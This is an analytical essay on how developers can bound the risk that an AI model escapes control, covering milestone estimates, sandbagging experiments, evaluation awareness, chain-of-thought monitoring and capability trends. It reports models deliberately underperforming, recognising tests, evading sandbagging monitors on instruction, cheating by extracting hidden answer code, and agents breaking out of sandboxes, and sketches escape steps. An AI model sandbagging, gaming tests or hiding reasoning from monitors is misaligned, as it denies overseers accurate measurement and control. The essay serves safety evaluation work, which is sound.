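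### DeepMind's milestones

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind used step-splitting in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their tests included "self-proliferation" tasks, such as acquiring resources and setting up infrastructure. If a model never completed a whole task, they divided the task into milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates.

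One of these tasks, "Implement paper", has four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. From those 40 runs per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task in a single run. This 97.5% Bayesian limit assumes that, before testing, all success rates at each milestone were equally likely. Without milestones, a tester would need about 10,000 failures to reach a similar limit.

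That figure covers one trial. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same record to ask how many attempts a model that keeps trying could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt. The number of attempts depends on what happens after a failure.

| Largest number of attempts that the record covers | If every failure sends the agent back to the start | If the agent keeps its progress |
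|---|---|---|
| Total risk below 1% | 169 to 185 | 10 |
| Total risk below 0.1% | 19 or slightly more | 6 |

(The second row applies their formulas to the stricter limit.) For escape, the right-hand column is usually more realistic. An agent that has opened an account or copied a file to an outside server still has it after the next step fails, unless someone notices and removes it. When the agent keeps its progress like this, six attempts are only two more than the minimum needed to pass four milestones. So a record that appears to put the risk at one in 2,700 for a single trial supports a 0.1% claim only if the agent makes very few extra attempts.

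Even these numbers hold only if no alternative route exists, the prepared states are no harder than the ones an agent would reach by itself, and the attempts have no hidden common cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say the test results can't confirm those assumptions.

### Checking the method on tasks that models can do

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the milestone method on ten tasks, mainly from a public set of problems for AI assistants, that required Python code, command-line work and logic or mathematics. They chose tasks in which each step builds on the last, which should favour the method. Agents, mostly based on GPT-4o, attempted each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, so the researchers could compare the estimate from multiplying the milestone success rates with the real success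 rate on the whole task.

When they counted a run as successful only if the agent reached every milestone in the set order, the real success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, it fell outside for seven, and the method consistently underestimated the rate because agents had reached the answer in ways that the milestones didn't allow for.

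This is a small experiment on ordinary problems, and the real success rates were high enough to measure in 100 runs. It doesn't show how large the error would be for something a model does one time in 10,000. But the error understates the risk, and a model trying to escape can take many more detours than one solving a mathematics problem. For example, it could obtain money before or after it obtains a server.

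Phuong and colleagues also had a method for tasks on which the model fails even at single milestones, called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes several possible actions, the tester ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them, and a human expert picks the first that looks helpful. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has needed. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

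1 / (i × (i + 1)).

That is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. As Højmark and colleagues point out, the factor can never be higher than 1/2, even at a step where almost anything the model proposed would have worked. The estimate for a ten-step task therefore can't exceed 1/1,024, which is below one in a thousand, even for a model that always succeeds. In their experiments, the method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates were only weakly related to the real rates.

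So a developer shouldn't use expert best-of-N to support a numerical risk estimate. It is still a reasonable way to find out how much help a model needs and at which steps, which helps in judging the margin of safety.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A failed run normally shows only that it failed, but sometimes a tester can also measure how close it came to succeeding. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so for a short answer the tester can calculate how likely a harmful reply was even if the model never gave it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what a model will do across far more prompts than anyone has tested.

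The researchers generated prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured each prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer. Most of the risk came from a few unusually effective prompts. The best prompt in a large sample is more effective than the best in a small one, and they found that if its chance of success is 10⁻ˣ, then x shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

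Suppose that the most effective of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer one time in a million (x = 6), and the most effective of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (x = 4). If the exponent x keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the best of 100,000 about one time in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answers, even though the forecast is for a serious failure as the number of prompts grows.

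When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% of their forecasts for this kind of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the single most effective prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. These results are impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but less reassuring for a developer near the 0.1% limit, because a forecast of 0.02% that is too low by a factor of ten would mean a true risk of 0.2%.

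The method also assumes that test prompts come from the same source as real ones, and that attackers don't adapt to what they see. It is hard to apply to escape attempts because they consist of hundreds of commands with results in between, so there is no single output whose probability a tester could look up. If every run fails at an early step, she also has no near misses to extrapolate from. The method may be more useful for estimating propensity, because Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models take power-seeking actions. A developer could use it to estimate how often its model would take a first step towards escaping in billions of ordinary requests.

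### What software engineers found

Engineers who certify flight software faced the same difficulties decades ago because of aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing once, or 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at the same time.

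For a single attempt, a limit of one in a thousand is modest by comparison. In 1993, engineers following British nuclear guidelines could assume a failure rate as low as one in 10,000 each time safety-critical software had to act, which is ten times stricter than 0.1%. But a developer that promises a risk below 0.1% over a whole year is promising a rate of about one in nine million per hour, right at the edge of the range Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliable", which begins at one in ten million per hour. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the developer would need roughly 3,000 years of operation without an escape, added up over all the copies as if they were independent.

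Software engineers also tried to get around the problem by multiplying small probabilities. They had separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system would fail only if at least two versions were wrong at once. If three versions each fail independently one time in a million, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, objected that nobody could confirm the independence without the lengthy testing the method was meant to avoid. In one of their examples, joint failures are a thousand times as common as independence would imply, and a tester would probably still see none in 100 years.

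Knight and Leveson, whose work Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this can happen even if the programmers don't make the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Layers of security may fail together in the same way, since a company that leaves its login details unsecured probably also has poor monitoring.

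Littlewood and Strigini also did the Bayesian calculation for running time. If an engineer starts with no opinion and a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. She could conclude from the same test that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if she more or less believed it beforehand. They write that such a belief isn't always unreasonable, but it needs a scientific basis, and strong claims for methods of writing software usually have little evidence behind them.

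## Whether tests reveal everything a model can do

When statisticians calculate limits from a run of failures, they assume that a model with the ability would sometimes show it in the test. This assumption can fail in three ways. The testers may not have found the prompts, tools or number of attempts that bring out the ability (weak elicitation). The developer's safety training may make the model refuse the task. Or the model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Testers check for weak elicitation with better scaffolds and more attempts, and for refusals by testing a version of the model without the safety training. Sandbagging is the hardest to check for, and the main tool against it is fine-tuning the model on worked examples of the task.

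### How far effort moves a score

KernelBench is a public set of problems in which an AI agent has to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a model's basic calculations on a GPU. The original test ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with a minimal scaffold and cost less than a dollar per problem. Even the best result for each problem made the programs only 5% faster on average. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR tested the same three models with tuned prompts and a scaffold that ran eight attempts at once, timed the resulting programs, and started new attempts from the more successful ones. With up to 300 attempts per problem, the average gain rose to 81%. Adding the newer o3-mini raised it to 101%.

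METR had also changed the set of problems, but it attributes the improvement mainly to the scaffold and the prompts. The project took about four engineer-weeks. Barnes told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the original scores suggested models could do basically nothing useful here.

Even METR's score was probably too low. It was still rising at 200 to 300 attempts, so METR hadn't found the point where more attempts stop helping. When METR fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions, the model almost caught up with o3-mini on a harder set of 14 problems, though that is a small sample. Barnes also said that the best 1% of a model's attempts are far better than its typical attempt, so a tester who runs a task twice will rarely see what a user might see in a hundred runs.

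This kind of effort would probably help more with some steps of an escape than with others. The KernelBench agents could measure every program they wrote and build on the fastest. An agent installing a model gets similar feedback, because the software either starts or produces an error message. An agent hiding from a machine's owner gets little feedback until the owner removes it. So a low-effort test is most likely to underestimate a model on the earlier steps of an escape.

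Refusals are easier to deal with, at least when the model says it is refusing. Testers can override them, as METR did in 2023, or leave those runs out, as Air and colleagues did. Barnes argues that developers should test the model before safety training, and with any cheap improvements available, because a thief or an insider could remove the safeguards. But Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that training a model not to refuse could leave one that still underperforms without saying so. The same could happen if a developer tried to erase dangerous knowledge but only suppressed it.

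### Why more failures don't reveal concealment

Barnes's argument about sandbagging concerned o1, an early reasoning model that wrote out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI hid this chain of thought from outsiders. In 20,000 tokens of reasoning, a model could recognise a METR test it had read about in training, work out that a high score would cause trouble, and deliberately produce a mediocre one. Barnes didn't think this was likely, but she argued that the test would give the same result for a weak model as for a capable one hiding its ability, so testers could rely only on their prior beliefs about which one they had.

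As in Kaur's formula, each failed test multiplies the odds that the model is hiding an ability rather than lacking it by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance that a hiding model fails divided by the chance that an incapable one does. If both always fail, the ratio is 1, and no number of failures changes the odds.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its model can't do a task, a 19% chance that it can and would pass half the time, and a 1% chance that it can but would fail every test on purpose. (These numbers are invented.)

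| Failed runs | Can't do the task | Can do it and tries | Can do it and hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% | almost 0% | 1.2% |

Ten failures practically rule out that the model is capable and trying. Ruling this out slightly raises the probability that the model is capable but hiding its ability, to 1.2%, and further testing doesn't change that figure. To end below 0.1%, the developer would have to start with a probability of hiding below about 0.08%, and it would need evidence from another source to support that starting figure.

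This is a particular problem for an inability argument, which assumes that the model would try its hardest to escape in use but also depends on it trying its hardest in the test. A model inclined to escape could, for the same reason, deliberately fail the test beforehand. Developers can also hide a model's abilities, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues compare to Volkswagen concealing its cars' emissions from regulators. Partly because of this possibility, METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it hadn't suppressed relevant abilities in GPT-5.

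### Experiments with hidden abilities

Models can underperform when told to. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues studied both prompted and trained sandbagging. In the prompted version, which *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts, they instructed a model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under ordinary instructions. Taylor and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models can adjust their performance to match a weaker system.

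Following an instruction to fail doesn't show a tendency to fail unprompted. Another experiment in *Lessons from a Chimp* tests for that tendency a little more directly. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform. The warning still pointed the model towards sandbagging, so this is weak evidence about what a model would do on its own.

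To study whether testers can recover a hidden ability, researchers need models that they know have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability by fine-tuning the models without the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions, and the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

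On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With demonstrations from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below its true level, no matter how many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

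Testers who can't demonstrate a task but can recognise success can instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. This often worked too, but the results depended on how well the model performed while locked. A locked model that was very bad at mathematics produced almost no correct solutions, so there was little to reward.

A developer testing for escape could use records of Claude Opus 4.6's successful runs in the Palisade experiment to show a model how to install a copy, but it would have no such records to demonstrate long-term survival.

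### AISI's auditing games

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether people who didn't know could find out. In their main game, a red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't, and gave some of them odd habits to confuse the blue team. The blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, and then 80 more in which they could train them. The tests included reasoning, programming, difficult science questions and hacking puzzles.

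The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging. The team probably exaggerated these estimates, because to win it had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest one.

| Model | What it was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
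| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd writing habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Before the team could train the models, it judged only one of the five correctly, Oak, and was wrongly confident that Cedar was the only one fit for release. Once it could train them, it judged Cedar and Maple correctly but switched to a wrong answer on Oak, so it got two of the five right.

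Cedar illustrates Barnes's argument. The red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in any record of its work. Yew shows how much the verdict depended on the blue team's expectations. It was a copy of a small, honest model that the team was already using for comparison, but it looked larger, so the team took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

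The team's probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly singled out Cedar. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

The team was much more reliable at recovering hidden abilities through fine-tuning than at identifying sandbagging models. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that task. Some honest models improved too, one of them by 10 percentage points on the science questions, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. For a developer that only wants to know what its model can do, the higher score is the relevant one either way.

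Oak is the more worrying case for a claim about escape risk. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained it on one solved hacking puzzle, and its score on hacking puzzles rose by about 35 percentage points. The blue team had run out of time to try this. It had trained Oak on other kinds of task, which didn't improve its hacking score. Anti-refusal training cut refusals almost to zero but lowered scores on most tasks.

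Greenblatt and colleagues found that when a model was hiding its ability on every kind of task tested, fine-tuning it on one kind often unlocked the others. Fine-tuning on a task where the model had nothing to hide wasn't very effective at unlocking hidden abilities. So training on ordinary programming could fail to expose an ability that a model hides only when a task looks like an escape, and the developer would have to train it on tasks very close to escape.

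Real sandbagging could be harder or easier to deal with than this. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist retraining in ways that Cedar and Oak didn't. But the red team had trained sandbagging directly into both models, so neither had to work out when to fail. A model that had to work this out might reveal its sandbagging in its chain of thought.

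### Models that recognise a test

A model has to recognise a test to hide an ability only from testers. Researchers usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by how often a model's chain of thought mentions that it may be in a test. Developers report several such figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results, and these figures have mostly gone up in 2026.

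OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which models redid the last step of 54,218 real programming tasks from the company's staff, using simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original work, done by a mix of models, the rate was 0.76%. OpenAI considers a second measure more informative, in which a model tried to tell the real run from Astra's simulated one. The model chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, near the 50% expected from guessing.

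Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Given these rates and a test period of only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

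Anthropic also reports significantly more spoken evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic noticed more of it in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos, although one set of data showed the opposite. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. The suppression made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on unspoken awareness, so the published rates are probably too low.

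Most of these figures come from tests of how models behave, where a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. In a capability test, testers often tell the model exactly what to do, and the result is still good if the model knows it is being tested but does its best. OpenAI therefore also looks for "oversight gaming", in which a model seems to act on its reasoning about graders or monitors in a way that undermines the result. Astra's rates of oversight gaming were sometimes higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's and sometimes lower. So there is no clear evidence that frontier models fail capability tests on purpose, but developers can no longer argue that their models wouldn't know when to do so.

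### Reading the model's reasoning

A chain of thought can distinguish a sandbagging model from an incapable one when both get the same score. If the sandbagging model writes that it intends to fail and the incapable one doesn't, the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. Without that text, evaluators again can't distinguish them. OpenAI says that from actions alone it would be difficult to tell conclusively whether a poor result was intentional.

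When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the difference comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI, tests by AISI suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have increased about tenfold.

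Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule in their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

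OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a plan too complicated for the model to carry out without writing it down should still be visible. This is more reassuring about a long escape attempt than about sandbagging, because Astra could evidently fail a test on request without revealing it.

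The loss of readable reasoning would also make investigations harder. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said investigators reconstructed the July attack on Hugging Face largely by reading the models' chains of thought. Other experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model run its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. They worried more about other companies adopting the design than about Astra itself. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it hasn't yet established what does.

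### How far the replies reach

One reply to Barnes's argument is that a model would have to hide its ability in every test, because a single success refutes the claim of inability. If a sandbagging model slipped up in 1% of its runs, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success in 300 runs. A series of 300 runs without a success is therefore strong evidence against careless hiding. In an earlier trial game at AISI, one sandbagger sometimes made mistakes that were obviously deliberate. But the calculation assumes that each run carries a small, independent chance of a slip, which doesn't hold if a model follows a settled policy, as Cedar did.

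A model also doesn't have to hide much. Oak underperformed on only one kind of task. But selective hiding can leave a suspicious gap between a model's results on different tasks. If Astra, which can break out of a hardened browser, failed to install ordinary software, the failure wouldn't be good evidence that it can't. Such gaps make it hard for current frontier models to hide their ability to carry out the technical steps of an escape. They don't help evaluators detect a hidden ability to survive long-term, because there are no established scores to compare a failure with.

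Another reply is that weaker models can't plan such a deception. This is convincing for GPT-2, but less so for GPT-4, which Barnes thought was close to being able to reason strategically about its own training if someone supplied the relevant facts. The argument no longer works for Astra. The small password-locked models also show that a model can underperform without planning to, if it was trained that way. So even for a weak model, the developer has to rule out that somebody trained it to fail, deliberately or by accident.

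Fine-tuning is the strongest reply, because it can recover a hidden ability even if no one detects that the model is hiding it. If fine-tuning exposes a hidden ability 95% of the time and the model still fails afterwards, the developer whose estimate was stuck at 1.2% can lower it to about 0.06%, which is below the 0.1% limit. With a success rate of only 80%, the estimate would fall to 0.25%, which is still above the limit.

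Nobody has measured the recovery rate for long tasks like escape. The main AISI game had only two sandbagging models, and recovering both is compatible with a true rate as low as 22%. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well during training and go back to sandbagging elsewhere, or fail so consistently that reinforcement learning has no successes to reward.

For tasks that people can demonstrate, a developer could measure how often fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability in its own model. It could make password-locked versions of the model, have a separate team fine-tune them without the password, and count how many regained the ability. If all 59 of 59 versions did, the developer could be 95% confident that the recovery rate was above 95%, provided the versions differed enough to count as independent trials. The result would apply only to password-locked abilities, and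 a model that had learned to sandbag in some other way might be harder to unlock.

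## From the test environment to months of real use

Even when a model does its best in a test, it is working in an environment the testers built, usually with one scaffold and for a few days or weeks. The developer's claim covers months of use on other people's computers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce real settings and, after this year's escapes from test environments, shouldn't try to. The developer therefore has to judge how much real use differs from the test, and whether the differences raise or lower the risk.

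### Where reality is harder

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes several differences METR has named between its software tasks and real work. In the tasks, a computer scores every answer, no other agents compete with the model, few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize mistakes. An escaped model would have opponents and bills to pay, and one careless command could expose it.

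Witkin objects that people use success on clean tasks to predict success on messy ones. This is a fair objection to claims about what models can do, but it does little to weaken an inability argument, which relies on the model's failures.

Biology has an example of a test that was easier than the real task. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a separate laboratory trial with 153 people found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed a series of steps.

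Something similar seems to happen inside AI companies. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the company's own research tasks of that length without human help in October 2026. They finished only 25% when the task was to write inference and serving software, which runs models for users. Claude Opus 4.6 got a copied model running in 81% of its Palisade runs. Building a production service is a much bigger job than running a single copy, so the 25% and 81% figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat 81% as a forecast for unfamiliar systems.

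Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference by comparing data from inside OpenAI and Google with what METR's chart would predict. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Naam found that the real time horizon at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long.

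That discount shouldn't apply equally to every step of an escape. Installing a copy is much like a METR task, but staying hidden for months takes judgement, and models are weaker at that. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. So Naam's figures are better evidence that a model would struggle to survive than that it would fail to install itself.

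### Where reality is easier

A model in real use can attempt a task more times than a tester allows. How much the extra attempts help depends on why the model failed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the same task would help only where the results were mixed.

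But a model looking for a computer can also change the task by choosing another target. Suppose that one suitable machine in 10,000 has no password, and that the model can break into those and no others. On a machine picked at random, it would have a 0.01% chance of success, a tenth of the limit. If 100,000 such machines are reachable from the internet and the model can check them all, it will find about ten. A realistic test on a typical machine would miss this completely. (A model trying to steal its own weights has less choice, because they are on its developer's network.)

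People can also do the parts of an escape that the model can't. This reverses the case CSIS describes, in which AI fills the gaps left by a person's money, skills and equipment. An accomplice can pass identity checks and may already own the right GPUs, so the model wouldn't need to obtain hardware. A test without human help therefore doesn't support a claim that includes every permitted user.

Testers also rarely think to simulate carelessness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July started from sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet.

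A developer can't assume that these errors cancel out, even if they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose its tests suggest a risk of 0.05%, half the limit, but the true figure could just as well be ten times lower or ten times higher. If the three values are equally likely, the average is

(0.005% + 0.05% + 0.5%) ÷ 3 = 0.185%,

almost twice the limit. An error upwards adds far more risk than an equally large error downwards removes, so uncertainty about realism raises the estimate even when the tests aren't biased.

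### What can change while the weights stay the same

The same weights may be able to do more six months after release than on the first day, because somebody may write a better scaffold or connect the model to a new tool such as a payment service. Customers may also fine-tune the model, which changes the weights, but a developer that offers fine-tuning has to include the fine-tuned models in its claim.

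The scaffold tests described earlier give some idea of how large these gains can be. METR's improvement on KernelBench took only about four engineer-weeks, far less work than a popular model's users might do in a year. According to METR's tracker page, a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including choosing and adjusting a scaffold.

The new scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows from 5% to 71% multiplied its odds of success by about 46. If a later scaffold multiplied the odds of a successful escape by the same factor, a one-in-10,000 chance would rise to about 0.46%, well over the 0.1% limit. The initial chance would have to be below about one in 46,000 to stay under that limit. Most improvements are probably much smaller, and both examples involve older models and narrow tasks. Still, a developer that makes no allowance for better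 scaffolds is in effect claiming that its own testers found the best one anyone will find during deployment.

Newer signs suggest that a model's measured time horizon can understate what people get out of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 essay by a METR employee, mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run). These jobs would take people weeks or months. The agents did them imperfectly, but better than a naive reading of their time horizons would have suggested. Unlike an escape, both jobs have very clear specifications.

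METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement partly because the model brought no "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Affordances are what a model can access and act on, and a new tool can change them without further training. CSIS recommends that government agencies require a new assessment after material changes in a model's performance. For escape, it would be safer to reassess when the tools or fine-tuning options change, because users may have had the better performance for weeks before anyone notices it.

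The risk from a fixed model can also change as the technology around it improves. In the Palisade experiment, closed models installed an open one, so a closed model that never improves could install a stronger open model next year. But defenders also get better tools, so a fixed model doesn't always become more dangerous over time. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the July break-in in hours rather than days.

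### The next model starts from a higher level

Successive models have improved much faster than any one model is likely to improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 update.

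If a developer knew how many times longer a model's horizon would have to be before escape became feasible, it could estimate how long that margin would last across new models:

time until the margin closes = doubling time × log₂(margin).

| Margin, as a multiple of the current time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 4 months | 7 months |
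| 8 | 11 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 40 | 19 months | 21 months | 37 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 27 months | 47 months |

If time horizons double every four months, an eightfold margin is gone in a year. A 40-fold margin, about the size of the gap Naam finds between METR's chart and real work, would last less than two years. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the chart suggests, which would give developers more time. But agents are getting better at real work too. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour assignments in March 2026 and twice that share in October, and their success rate on four-to-eight-hour assignments rose from 13% to 35%.

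The doubling trend describes successive models, not one unchanged model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Three doublings over the next year would give its successors a horizon of about 18 hours, but GPT-5 itself, in the same scaffold, would still be at about 2 hours 17 minutes. So a developer making a claim about one model over a year should allow for better scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, but not for three doublings. It does have to allow for the trend if it wants to apply the same argument to its next model.

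The next model also tends to arrive soon. Within a few months of GPT-6 Astra's release, the blogger Zvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. He thought it was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. A new model may improve a lot at one step of an escape and get worse at another, so a developer can't scale up all the old model's results in line with the trend.

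The trend may be speeding up. In November, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to reach that estimate, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, an eightfold margin would last six months instead of twelve. The estimate is too rough to use in a forecast, and METR based it on scores from well-specified tests, but it is a good reason not to rely on a margin that barely covers the time until the next release.

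### When models outgrow the test

These calculations all require a time horizon, and METR can no longer measure one well for the strongest models. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but only five of those take 16 hours or longer.

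That was already too few for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the following month. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

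GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates, each based on a different way of handling the runs in which it had caught the model cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
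| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Excluding the cheating runs leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data, and the ends of the interval are then more than three years of progress apart.

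For a claim about escape, there is no obviously right way to count the cheating. Counting it as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks it may never have tried to do honestly, while counting it as success treats a model that found the answer as if it had done days of work. But finding a weakness in a test environment and using it to get around the rules is closer to what an escape requires than many of the official tasks are, so a cautious developer shouldn't rely on the 11.3-hour figure.

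METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly more capable than the best existing models. That is reasonable, but it compares the model with other models rather than with the capabilities needed to escape. If those models are close to being able to escape, a model at the same level is too.

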